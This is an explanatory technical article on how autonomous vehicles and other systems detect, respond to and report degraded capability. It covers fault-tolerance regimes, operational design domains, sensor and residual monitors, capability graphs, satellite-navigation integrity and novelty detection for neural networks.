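# How autonomous systems detect, act on and report reduced capability

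## What it means for an autonomous system to be degraded

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task, such as driving a bus, without a person directing each step. It is degraded when it keeps working with less capability than it normally has, or with less assurance that its capability is intact. Much of the vocabulary comes from fault tolerance, the design of systems that withstand broken parts, and it doesn't fully cover driverless vehicles. With no driver aboard, the vehicle must be able to detect that a lens is dirty or that the rain is heavier than any in its tests, and someone has to decide in advance what it may then do and whom it should tell.

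A hypothetical driverless shuttle carries passengers around a fixed loop in a town, and a control-room supervisor watches it along with several others. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, would put it at Level 4 because it drives itself under defined conditions and needs no human driver to mitigate risk. It has four cameras, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its makers designed it for day and night, for light and moderate rain, and for speeds up to 50 km/h, but they tested it only in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 40 km/h and with every sensor clean. This afternoon the rain is moderate, and mud covers part of the front left camera. The shuttle is doing 30 km/h, and no one has seen it make a mistake.

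### The basic terms

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) uses the definition of a fault in ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part or a whole system fail, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour. A camera with mud on one corner of its lens therefore has a fault but has not failed. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) places degradation between fault and failure. A fault causes degradation if it reduces performance and failure if it removes a function.

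Degraded operation is continued operation in a degraded state, and a degradation mode is a specific, named form of that state, such as "one camera obscured". Usage of "degraded" varies. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) cites work by Colwell and colleagues in which a degraded vehicle can still drive and may finish its trip, but the paper also applies the word to a vehicle that cannot continue and has called for remote help. By the definition above, a vehicle that cannot continue is no longer in degraded operation and needs a fallback.

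The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate. SAE's definition, quoted in *Setting AI in context* (2022), covers environment, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as a restricted region of a larger operational domain, most of which the vehicle was not engineered to handle. The evaluated envelope, which can be smaller still, is the set of conditions, configurations and tasks for which test evidence supports a stated level of performance. This afternoon's rain is inside the shuttle's ODD but outside its evaluated envelope. The muddy camera is also outside the envelope because every test used clean cameras.

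A monitor is a component that checks another component, the environment or the whole system during operation. For example, a monitor might be software that checks camera images for blurred patches. The system uses its monitors' output to determine its degradation posture, which is its current declared level of capability. Different industries use different status categories for this posture. A gate is a rule that permits, restricts or forbids an action or operating mode, usually based on the posture. An example is "No faster than 20 km/h with a camera obscured".

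A fallback is the system's response when it can no longer continue its task as intended. It either hands over control or brings itself to a safer state. SAE International (2016), in an edition since superseded, gave two triggers: a failure that affects driving performance and an exit from the operational design domain (ODD). A note to the definition adds that a system able to drive is not necessarily able to perform the fallback. Later papers differ on what counts as a fallback. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) includes a human safety driver or a manoeuvre that ends the trip, often by controlled braking, whereas *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) also includes a switch to a degraded driving function. Comparing how often two fleets fell back therefore requires knowing which definition each operator used.

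The stable state that a fallback aims for, usually a standstill, is called the minimal risk condition. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous in SAE's text. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448 equated the minimal risk condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished the two. They agree with the distinction, and read the condition as the state the safety mechanisms bring the vehicle to, where the risk may still be too high. For example, a shuttle that stops just past a blind bend in the rain has reached its minimal risk condition but may not be safe. The UN's 2026 texts use a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition". *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle rules, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated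 risk condition". The companion guidance, UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), is still a draft and could be adopted in March 2027.

### What a system can still do after a fault

Switching off is the simplest response to a fault, but it can be dangerous. *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*, by Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser, considers cars that follow one another closely on a motorway under automatic control while their drivers are not ready to react at short notice. A car that loses its radio link is no longer told when the car ahead is about to brake. In the paper's design, the car keeps driving using its own distance sensor and leaves a longer gap, because the sensor detects braking only after it has begun.

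Engineers have several words for such behaviour, and Stolte and colleagues found that authors used them inconsistently. Some used "fail-operational" for a system that kept its full function after a fault, and others for one that kept just enough function to reach a stop. Stolte and colleagues propose a taxonomy based on whether a system with a given combination of faults, *f*, is in a safe state, meaning one without unreasonable risk, and whether it still provides its specified function. They set *o(f)* to 1 if the system is safe and functioning, 0 if it is safe but has stopped functioning, and −1 otherwise. If the system still functions, they then compare the performance available after the fault, *p*ₐ*(f)*, with the nominal performance, *p*ₙₒₘ, expected of a fault-free system.

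| Regime | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* ≥ *p*ₙₒₘ | Electronic steering loses one of two motors, and the other supplies all the torque required |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ*(f)* < *p*ₙₒₘ | An engine in "limp home" mode continues the trip at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | An automated vehicle abandons its trip and an emergency system stops it in a safe state |

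Whatever leaves *o(f)* at −1 is fail-unsafe.

The regime depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In the steering example, the faulty motor applies no torque, so the motor alone is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor covers the full torque range, and fail-degraded if it covers only part of the range but enough to drive safely. Similarly, software that discards the muddy images makes the shuttle's camera fail-safe, while the regime of the shuttle depends on what the remaining sensors can do.

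Whether a label such as "fail-operational" holds also depends on the faults considered. Twenty distinct faults can combine in more than a million ways, and Stolte and colleagues point out that one uncovered combination is enough to invalidate a label given to the entire system. Calling a vehicle "fail-operational" is therefore not very informative unless the manufacturer specifies which faults the label covers. They also concede that nobody had yet validated their scheme in series development, and that sorting faults into discrete items may not be practical in real systems. Mud, for example, spreads gradually, so someone has to decide how much of it counts as a fault.

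The taxonomy's starting assumptions leave a larger gap for the shuttle. It assumes that the specification is sufficient, that the technology's limits are completely known, and that a system without faults can always stay safe. In heavy rain, a shuttle with six clean sensors has no fault, so it counts as operational even if it can no longer pick out a cyclist in time.

### Three causes and the reports they need

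Mud on a shuttle's lens causes a loss of internal capability in that shuttle but doesn't affect the others on the loop. A useful report includes the affected component, when the trouble began and what capability remains, and it should reach a technician who can clean the lens.

Rain is a harsher outside condition that can shorten the range of sensors even when they are working perfectly. The supervisor needs the measured rainfall and the limit it has passed, for every shuttle on the loop at once. Repairs won't help, but the restriction can end when the weather clears.

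A system can also be degraded because evidence about its performance is missing. If a shuttle has never been tested in moderate rain, nobody knows how often it would miss a pedestrian in those conditions, although it may be driving well. A broken rain gauge creates a similar problem because the shuttle cannot determine which conditions it is in. SAE's two triggers from 2016, a system failure and an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), do not cover the untested shuttle if its sensors are clean, because nothing has failed and it is still within its ODD. The report must state what is unknown, and the people who can act on it are those who plan the tests. Driving slowly reduces the possible harm but does not supply the missing evidence, which a successful test campaign would provide without any change to the vehicle.

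If all of this reached the control room only as "perception degraded", the supervisor might send a technician to clean a lens that was already clean, or wait for the sky to clear while mud dried on the lens. The lack of test evidence would go unnoticed once the weather improved, then cause the same problem in the next storm.

Separating the causes during operation is harder than defining them. Schubert and colleagues describe a vehicle approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. Its safety engineers would like to monitor the probability of a missed detection, but the vehicle cannot measure this directly, so they use proxies. They can estimate the perception model's uncertainty, for instance from the disagreement among several models that process the same scene, and they can track weather, time of day and speed, all of which affect perception. Mud, rain and an unfamiliar scene could each increase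 the disagreement, so engineers cannot identify the cause from the disagreement alone.

The causes also interact. A smear on a sensor that has no effect on a dry day may hide a pedestrian in the rain, so the same fault can leave a vehicle fail-operational in some weather and fail-degraded in other weather. Stolte and colleagues therefore want designers to establish nominal and available performance for specified environmental conditions.

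### Good and bad performance, inside and outside the envelope

Whether a system performs well depends on what the task demands. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) distinguishes having a capability from performing it well enough for a given task and operating domain. It scores a capability's reliability as the error variance the task allows divided by the system's actual error variance. The score is zero if the actual variance exceeds the allowed variance. In the paper's lane-keeping example, a demanding task might allow a deviation of 4% of the lane's width and an easy one 20%. If we treat these figures as standard deviations, a hypothetical vehicle with a standard deviation of 10% would score 20²/10², or 4, on the easy task and zero on the demanding one, with the same hardware and the same driving.

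How well the system performs in this sense does not depend on whether anyone has tested it under the present conditions, so the shuttle can be in any of four situations.

| | Performs well | Performs badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the envelope** | Clean sensors, light rain, braking in good time: normal operation | Clean sensors, light rain, late braking: an undetected fault, or tests that missed something |
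| **Outside the envelope** | Muddy camera, moderate rain, no error observed: an untested state with a good result so far | Muddy camera, moderate rain, late braking: grounds for restriction or fallback |

Late braking in light rain should worry the makers most, because their tests gave them reason to expect the vehicle to brake on time. It also casts doubt on every other trip for which they relied on those tests.

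The shuttle is untested and apparently fine this afternoon, and this is the state an operator would be most tempted to leave out of the record. Nothing has gone wrong, and a supervisor who receives a notice about every uneventful trip will soon stop reading them. That is a reasonable argument against raising an alarm, but the state can still be reported without one, and a line in a log may be enough.

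The first reason for the log entry is that an uneventful trip proves little. If moderate rain made the shuttle dangerously overlook a pedestrian once every 100 km on average, a rate no town would accept, it would still complete a 5 km loop without a miss about 95 times in 100. *Setting AI in context* holds that no level of safety can be guaranteed for behaviour outside the ODD. Untested conditions inside the ODD are only somewhat better, because the system is meant to handle them but no results show that it can.

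Leaving out the good trips would also make it impossible to tell how often the bad ones occur. The rate of late stops in moderate rain is a thousand times higher if three occur in 50 km than if three occur in 50,000 km, so calculating it requires a record of all driving in such rain, called the exposure. The makers would need the same record to judge whether to extend the system's operating envelope.

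A further reason is that a system loses time to respond if it declares itself degraded only after driving badly. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that identify an approaching limit of the ODD and trigger a reduced mode before performance becomes unsafe. If dusk falls while it is raining, the shuttle should already have reported to the supervisor that it left its tested conditions an hour earlier.

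### The path from detection to report

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Colwell and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which health monitors feed a manager that restricts the operational design domain (ODD) according to the system's current health. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within specification, and a supervisor program selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre. For example, a shuttle with clean sensors might be allowed to drive in moderate rain. If mud then covered a camera, the manager could restrict the shuttle to dry weather and light rain, putting it outside its ODD even though the weather had not changed. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes a stricter approach for remotely driven vehicles, in which the capability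 of the degraded mode defines the full ODD from the outset. This presumably rules out some trips that a fully working vehicle could make, but it prevents the vehicle from driving where its degraded mode could not cope.

These designs deal with decisions about driving, but people also need the information. Monitors detect a reduction in capability, and software combines their signals into a posture. Gates then determine what the posture permits, and a fallback begins if too little capability remains. The supervisor receives a warning, a log records the episode, and the operator reports it to the authorities where the rules require it. If the software keeps only "perception degraded" when it combines the signals, neither the technician nor the authorities can learn from the log that mud caused the problem.

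## Detecting faults, blocked sensors and departures from operating limits

A monitor can test only for problems its designers thought of. If the shuttle's front left camera had mud on it, the camera would still pass several ordinary checks, because it would run at a normal temperature and send pictures of the right size on time. This would be a missed detection, meaning that a monitor gives no warning although capability has fallen. A false alarm is a warning when capability is intact. The table lists common monitors for problems that engineers can anticipate.

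| Monitor | Input | Test | Output | Typical missed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and timeout | Regular messages from a component | Did the last one arrive within the allowed time? | Present or missing | A camera that sends muddy pictures punctually |
| Range check | One value, such as battery voltage | Is it between fixed limits? | Normal, warning or failure | A wrong value inside the limits |
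| Plausibility check by residual | A measurement and a prediction of it | Is the difference small compared with the expected noise? | Consistent or inconsistent | A slow drift that also affects the prediction |
| Comparison of redundant sensors | Several measurements of the same thing | Do they agree within their normal errors? | Agreement or disagreement | An error that all the sensors share |
| Blockage detection | Camera images or lidar returns | Does a patch stay blurred or dark while the vehicle moves? | The blocked area | A thin film that dims the whole image evenly |
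| ODD check | Rainfall, light, road type, position | Is each within the design limits? | Inside or outside the ODD | Permitted conditions in a combination nobody tested |

### Heartbeats and fixed limits

Reschka, Böhmer and colleagues, in *A Surveillance and Safety System based on Performance Criteria and Functional Degradation*, describe the monitors in Leonie, a Volkswagen estate car that drove itself on Braunschweig's inner ring road with a safety driver aboard. A program called the Control Watchdog collects heartbeats from the car's sensors, computers and software modules. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive within a preset time, the watchdog calls for automated driving to stop and informs the people in the car. It also uses the heartbeats to check for delays, by adding up the cycle times of every module between the detection of an event and braking. The total must stay under one second for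 the car to react at least as fast as a human driver.

Leonie's sensor heartbeats contain sensor data, so they show that a sensor is sending data. The perception software, not the watchdog, has to check whether the data are correct. The watchdog also uses the heartbeats and a fixed model of the sensors to estimate the area that the car can see, so it would still include the full area covered by a sensor caked in mud, as long as that sensor kept sending data.

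A computer that has failed completely cannot report its own failure, so Schubert and colleagues suggest monitoring its heartbeat from separate hardware. The timeout must also suit the vehicle. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe a NASA drone whose monitor declares the autopilot failed after more than 10 seconds without a heartbeat. At 30 km/h, the shuttle would travel 83 metres in that time.

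The drone also has fixed limits for its satellite navigation. The warning level is eight satellites or 5 metres of horizontal uncertainty, and the failure level is six satellites or 10 metres. For the battery, software estimates the remaining flight time from temperature, voltage and current, then compares it with a minimum of 200 seconds. Spacecraft engineers use similar pairs of limits, which they call yellow and red. In *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, Bajwa recommends combining these limits with a "persistence" setting, which requires a value to stay past its limit for some time before it counts as a violation. This filters out brief noise but delays the response to a real fault. Bajwa cites NASA's Kepler spacecraft, which entered its protective safe mode several times because sensor noise triggered false alarms.

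### Residual tests and redundant sensors

Fixed limits are crude because a value can be normal in general and impossible at a given moment. The shuttle may drive at 40 km/h, but it cannot reach that speed a tenth of a second after doing 30. A residual test therefore compares each measurement *y* with a prediction *ŷ*:

*r* = *y* − *ŷ*, with a warning if |*r*| > *kσ*

Here *r* is the residual, *σ* is its standard deviation when everything works, and *k* is a multiple that the designers choose. *σ* has to cover errors in both the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the shuttle predicts a speed of 8.3 m/s from its last known speed and its accelerometer, and the wheel sensor measures 8.9 m/s. If *σ* is 0.15 m/s, the residual of 0.6 m/s equals 4*σ*, so the monitor gives a warning if *k* = 3 but not if *k* = 5.

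The following figures assume ten checks per second and independent, normally distributed noise. The third column is for a sudden fault that shifts the measurement by 4*σ*. The last column is for a fault that grows by 0.1*σ* per second. It ignores noise and assumes the drift does not affect the prediction.

| *k* | False alarms per hour | Chance that one check misses the sudden fault | Time for the drift to reach the threshold |
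|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,640 | 2% | 20 s |
| 3 | 97 | 16% | 30 s |
| 4 | 2.3 | 50% | 40 s |
| 5 | 0.02 | 84% | 50 s |

A higher multiple makes false alarms rarer, but each check is more likely to miss a fault. If the fault lasts, a miss only delays detection. At *k* = 5, each check has a 16% chance of catching the sudden fault, so detection takes about 0.6 seconds on average. A fault that lasts for only one or two checks will probably go unnoticed.

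Waiting for several exceedances in a row can improve the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. If the monitor uses *k* = 3 and waits for three in a row, it gives a false alarm about once in 1,400 hours and still catches the sudden fault in 0.4 seconds on average. This result depends heavily on the noise being independent from one check to the next. A rough stretch of road that shakes the sensor for half a second could produce three exceedances as easily as one.

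A second sensor can replace the prediction. If two sensors disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. With three, it can take a majority vote. Leonie's lidar and radar cover some of the same areas, which helps if one of them breaks but helps less if heavy rain impairs both.

Satellite receivers use the same principle. A receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so signals from four satellites always fit perfectly and leave no residual. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) explains that a receiver needs at least five satellites to detect a faulty one and at least six to exclude it. With six, it can drop each satellite in turn and check the remaining five against each other.

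### Blockage and the limits of the ODD

Mud on a lens is harder to define as a fault than a missing heartbeat signal. A blockage detector can look for patches that stay the same while the rest of the scene moves, but a clear sky or a long white lorry may also look uniform for a while. Schubert and colleagues' examples of what could impair a perception function include direct sunlight, dirt or a plastic bag over part of the lens, and overheating. The experts in their example propose a temperature reading and a flag that shows whether perception is fully impaired. The shuttle's camera is only partly covered, so such a flag might never change. US investigators are examining whether Tesla's driver-assistance system fails to detect poor visibility.

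An ODD monitor measures the surroundings instead of the equipment. Leonie estimates road grip from rainfall, outdoor temperature, the car's sideways slip, interventions by its stability control, and the speed difference between the driven front wheels and the rear wheels. Designers then use their judgement to set rules. In one of Reschka and colleagues' examples, the grip score falls by one point for each degree below 4 °C, and each lost point lowers the car's maximum speed by 0.1 m/s. At −6 °C, its maximum speed would be 3.6 km/h lower. Direct signs of wheel slip are a useful check on the weather readings because ice can form or melt at the same air temperature.

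Location is easier to test, provided the map is right. The NASA drone has a separate monitor that compares the drone's position with the boundaries of permitted and forbidden areas. It also continuously calculates the path the drone would take if it lost all power and fell, and triggers an immediate landing if that path crosses a boundary. Another monitor checks twice a second for obstacles within 50 feet (15 metres), but it uses a database loaded before take-off, so it would miss a crane put up that morning. Roadworks cause the same problem for a shuttle that looks up its road type on a map.

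This afternoon's rain is still inside the shuttle's operational design domain (ODD), so even a perfect ODD monitor would give no warning about it. To detect that it has left the range of conditions it was tested in, the shuttle needs a second set of limits taken from the test record. It could check both sets with the same rain gauge and clock.

NASA flew its drone 61 times with the monitors only logging decisions, and 54 times with the software able to command the autopilot. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the team did not deliberately damage the motors or autopilot in flight because it feared losing the aircraft. The flights therefore tested whether the software recognised hazards already in its database and chose the intended response. They did not measure how often it would miss a failing motor. Ancel and colleagues write that the virtual hazards gave good verification results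 but did not achieve full validation.

One flight included two real problems. First, the telemetry link to the ground weakened, and the commercial autopilot's own protection was the first to respond. NASA's radio monitor tracked a different link, the one to the pilot's hand controller. Later, the battery monitor detected a low charge, which the ground operator confirmed.

### Capability graphs

Each of these monitors covers one part or condition, but the decision to keep driving depends on whether the vehicle can still brake, steer and keep to its speed. A capability graph connects the two by breaking a driving skill down into the lower-level skills it requires, and then into the functions and parts those skills depend on. Andreas Reschka, who led the work on Leonie's monitors, called these structures "skill graphs" when used in design and "ability graphs" when a running vehicle attaches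 a performance measure to each skill.

*A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor built on this principle for a vehicle from the German research project UNICARagil. To follow a set speed, the vehicle must be able to accelerate, decelerate and estimate its own motion. Acceleration depends on four electric motors, one per wheel, and motion estimation depends on software that combines satellite, inertial and wheel measurements.

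The lowest elements of the graph receive direct measurements, such as a motor's error flag or the uncertainty of the position estimate. The monitor then works upwards through a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probable state of each element from the states of those it depends on. Each element can be good, probably good, probably bad or bad. Experts write an if-then rule for every combination, which for the four motors alone makes 256. The software converts these rules into probabilities, then reduces the four probabilities for each element to one score:

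*b* = 0.5 + (*B*₁ + *wB*₂ − *wB*₃ − *B*₄)/2

*B*₁ to *B*₄ are the probabilities of the four states, ordered from good to bad, and *w*, set to 0.33, determines how much the two "probably" states count. An element scores 100% if its probability of being "good" is 1, and 66.5% if its probability of being "probably good" is 1.

In the test scenario, the vehicle drives along a straight one-way road at 50 km/h. One or two motors fail, and then the vehicle's position estimate becomes less certain, as it might when buildings block satellite signals.

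| Simulated events | Score for "accelerate" | Lowest score for controlling speed |
|---|---|---|
| One motor fails | about 63% | about 54% |
| Two motors fail | about 37% | below 34% |
| One motor fails, then position uncertainty rises | about 63% | 34% |
| Two motors fail, then position uncertainty rises | about 37% | about 27% |

These scores are for following a set speed, where the experts judged that the worst required skill determines the score. The scores for stopping stayed much higher because stopping depends mainly on the brakes. The paper suggests ruling out manoeuvres that score below 50%, which would leave only stopping after both events.

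The researchers ran this test in simulation, inserting faults into data recorded in the real vehicle. They assumed that information about a motor failure reached the monitor instantly and that the brakes and computers worked perfectly. The experiment therefore tested how a known fault propagates through the graph, not how reliably the vehicle would detect one. The expert rules hold only for that one scenario, and covering a wide range of scenarios would require an impractical number of rules. The researchers also warn against basing the release of a safety-critical system on expert intuition, and propose replacing the rules with relationships derived from measurements.

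A graph is also useless without the measurements it needs. In March 2026, Schubert and colleagues published a process for choosing these measurements, developed in autotech.agil, UNICARagil's successor. Safety engineers work down from a hazard, such as a collision on a pedestrian crossing, to something measurable. Specialists in each function work up from known failures. Coordinators merge the two lists and record each measurement's unit, possible range and, ideally, uncertainty. System architects then try to build the connections that deliver the measurements. Any measurement they cannot connect is unavailable while the vehicle is running.

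The project, which involved about 40 institutions, applied the process to the design of four prototype vehicles. The paper's results are about how people worked together; for example, clear roles made it easier to find the right expert. It gives neither detection rates nor the thresholds at which a measurement should count as a problem. The Braunschweig researchers have worked out in some detail how to organise monitoring, but these two papers do not show how well it would detect degradation on the road.

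### Satellite navigation integrity

Aviation has an exact rule for when a pilot must stop relying on satellite navigation. An aircraft cannot measure its own position error in flight, so its receiver calculates how large the error could plausibly be. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in a reference work hosted by the European Space Agency, defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the correctness of a navigation system's information, including its ability to warn them in time. Accuracy requirements typically cover 95% of errors, whereas integrity requirements cover between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. Four quantities make the idea precise:

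- The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without an alert.
- The time to alert is the longest allowed delay between the system going out of tolerance and the equipment announcing it.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit at any moment. Some definitions count only errors that last longer than the time to alert.
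- The protection level is a calculated bound on the position error. The probability that the true error exceeds it must be no greater than the target integrity risk.

If the protection level is greater than the alert limit, the system counts as unavailable for that operation, even if the true error is tiny.

The receiver calculates its protection levels using corrections to the satellite signals and information about their likely errors, both broadcast by an augmentation system such as WAAS in the United States or EGNOS in Europe. LPV-200 approaches use these systems to guide an aircraft horizontally and vertically down to 200 feet, where the pilot decides whether to land. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *WAAS PAN Report 95* counts LPV-200 as available when the horizontal protection level is below 40 metres and the vertical level is below 35 metres. For EGNOS, Navipedia gives an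 integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million, and a time to alert of under 6 seconds.

The magazine Coordinates reported measurements of SouthPAN, the augmentation system of Australia and New Zealand, in which protection levels stayed within 13.11 metres horizontally and 20.55 metres vertically 95% of the time. Both values are below the limits for LPV-200, so it would be available. Protection levels peaked when the receiver was using fewer satellites.

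Coordinates' *GNSS constellation specific monthly analysis summary March 2026* (2026) reports that, on a representative day that month, the horizontal protection level of India's system, GAGAN, was typically between 9 and 30 metres, but its vertical protection level occasionally exceeded 50 to 70 metres. With protection levels of 20 metres horizontally and 55 metres vertically, an aircraft would pass the horizontal test for LPV-200 but fail the vertical one, so the pilot could not use that approach. The ordinary LPV approach would also be unavailable, because its vertical limit is 50 metres, according to FAA's *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions*. If the vertical protection level were 45 metres, LPV would be available but LPV-200 would not.

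Engineers check the protection levels afterwards with a Stanford diagram. For each moment they plot the true error, measured at a site whose position they already know, on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal are moments when the bound held. These hypothetical points use the vertical alert limit of 35 metres:

| True error | Protection level | Result |
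|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 20 m | Available, and the bound holds |
| 3 m | 55 m | Unavailable: the pilot loses the approach, but nothing has misled them |
| 25 m | 20 m | Misleading information: the bound is wrong, but the error is tolerable |
| 40 m | 20 m | Hazardously misleading information: the error is intolerable and the system counts as available |

In satellite navigation, the second row is called a false alarm and the fourth a missed detection, and the rule allows far more false alarms than missed detections. Navipedia calls it an integrity failure when the error exceeds the protection level for longer than the time to alert and no alarm sounds.

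Tossaint and colleagues point out that the diagram usually includes every satellite in view, so good signals can hide the effect of a bad one. The bad signal would affect an aircraft more if it had lost some of the good ones. They therefore recalculated the error and protection level every second for every combination of four or more satellites. On one day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram for EGNOS's test system, which was not meant for safety-critical use, showed no misleading information, but the full version showed a very large number of misleading combinations. The operational EGNOS signal passed the stricter vertical test at every monitored site for more than three months in 2006.

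### Why the guarantee needs an error model

A protection level is set much like the threshold in a residual test, as a multiple of the standard deviation that errors should very rarely exceed. If vertical errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 metres, the true error would exceed 5.2 standard deviations, or about 21 metres, with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the real standard deviation were 8 metres, 21 metres would be only 2.6 standard deviations. The error would exceed that bound almost 1% of the time, over 40,000 times as often as intended, but the receiver would still calculate the same protection level.

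The difficult part is therefore knowing how large the errors can be, including under rare conditions. A threat model describes the events that could make the true error larger than the protection level. A review of lessons from WAAS, published by the National Academies, put the need for threat models first and found that the programme originally lacked them more than anything else. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) makes EGNOS's minimum performance conditional on GPS meeting its published standards and on receivers having the specified characteristics.

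Operating experience alone could hardly replace such a model. According to Flying, an aviation magazine, WAAS has had no recorded case of hazardously misleading information since its public release. That is encouraging, but showing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach would require about 15 million approaches without a case.

Some of this applies to the shuttle's own satellite positioning. A horizontal bound of 13 metres is adequate for a runway approach but would cover several lanes of a road. Pullen, Walter and Enge (2011) argue in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* that road and marine users do not need all of aviation's conservatism, and that removing the excess can shrink the bounds substantially.

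Errors from the shuttle's cameras are harder to bound than satellite errors. Satellite errors have a limited number of physical sources, such as the satellites' clocks and the upper atmosphere, and ground stations at known positions can measure their effects continuously. The most important camera error is missing a pedestrian, and the shuttle has no reference that would reveal the miss when it happens. The chance of a miss depends on the pedestrian's clothing, the light, the background, the position of any mud on the lens, and other factors that nobody has fully listed. Tests can provide an average miss rate for the conditions they covered, but that average does not bound the chance of a miss in the current image. A neural network's confidence score could serve as a protection level only if someone had shown how often it is wrong under the present conditions, including with mud on the lens.

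## Detecting when a learned component has become unreliable

The shuttle finds pedestrians with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Engineers train the network by showing it labelled images and adjusting the weights until its outputs match the labels. In service the weights stay fixed, and the computer performs the same kind of arithmetic on every image, however strange the scene. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in a grey rain cape can therefore pass every hardware check, as can the camera with mud on its lens.

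In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) call such a failure silent. The network outputs a list of objects, and if it misses a pedestrian, the software that plans the shuttle's path receives the same list as it would for an empty crossing.

A learned component may become unreliable because of a distribution shift, a difference between the data it was built and tested on and the data it now receives. Engineers can check for this kind of problem in several ways without knowing the right answer for the current image.

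### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector measures how far an input lies from the training data. A common version uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the features.
2. For each class, such as "pedestrian", they calculate the average features *μ* and a matrix *Σ* that describes how the features vary together.
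3. In service, the monitor takes the features *z* of each new image and calculates their Mahalanobis distance *d* from each class: *d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*z* − *μ*).
4. It gives a warning if even the nearest class is further away than a threshold.

With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average, as in a residual test. Outside-the-Box instead draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects anything outside them. The energy score combines the network's raw scores for all classes into one number, which shows whether any class fits the image well.

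### When unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should look for wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. They call an input "out of distribution" if it differs from the training data, and "out of model scope" if the particular network gets it wrong.

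The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, in three steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every image at the mildest step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones and ran two networks on all 27 pairs. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool a network. Since the researchers knew which collection each image came from, they could flag every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. With new kinds of object, the detector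 still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. With the altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The share of a network's mistakes that novelty detection can catch depends on how many of the images are unfamiliar. A network with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 mistakes on 10,000 familiar images. If it also receives 10,000 images of objects it has no label for, all of which it will misclassify, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 mistakes, or 94%. If it receives only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. A shuttle on a fixed loop encounters mostly familiar scenes, so novelty detection could miss most of its mistakes.

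Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the task was to catch errors or to spot unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at the other task. Choosing a monitor by how well it spots unfamiliar images could therefore mean picking one that catches fewer errors. Later papers that adopt this distinction include *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies it to aircraft that land by camera.

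There is still a good case for novelty scores. They require no examples of failure, which are scarce when a system rarely fails, and some unfamiliar inputs guarantee an error, as when a network that can only output "cat" or "dog" is shown a frog. The objection that novelty scores reject correct answers matters less if the monitor only logs unfamiliar images and doesn't discard any answers. Flagging a correct answer then does almost no harm, and the log entry is evidence that the shuttle may have left its evaluated envelope.

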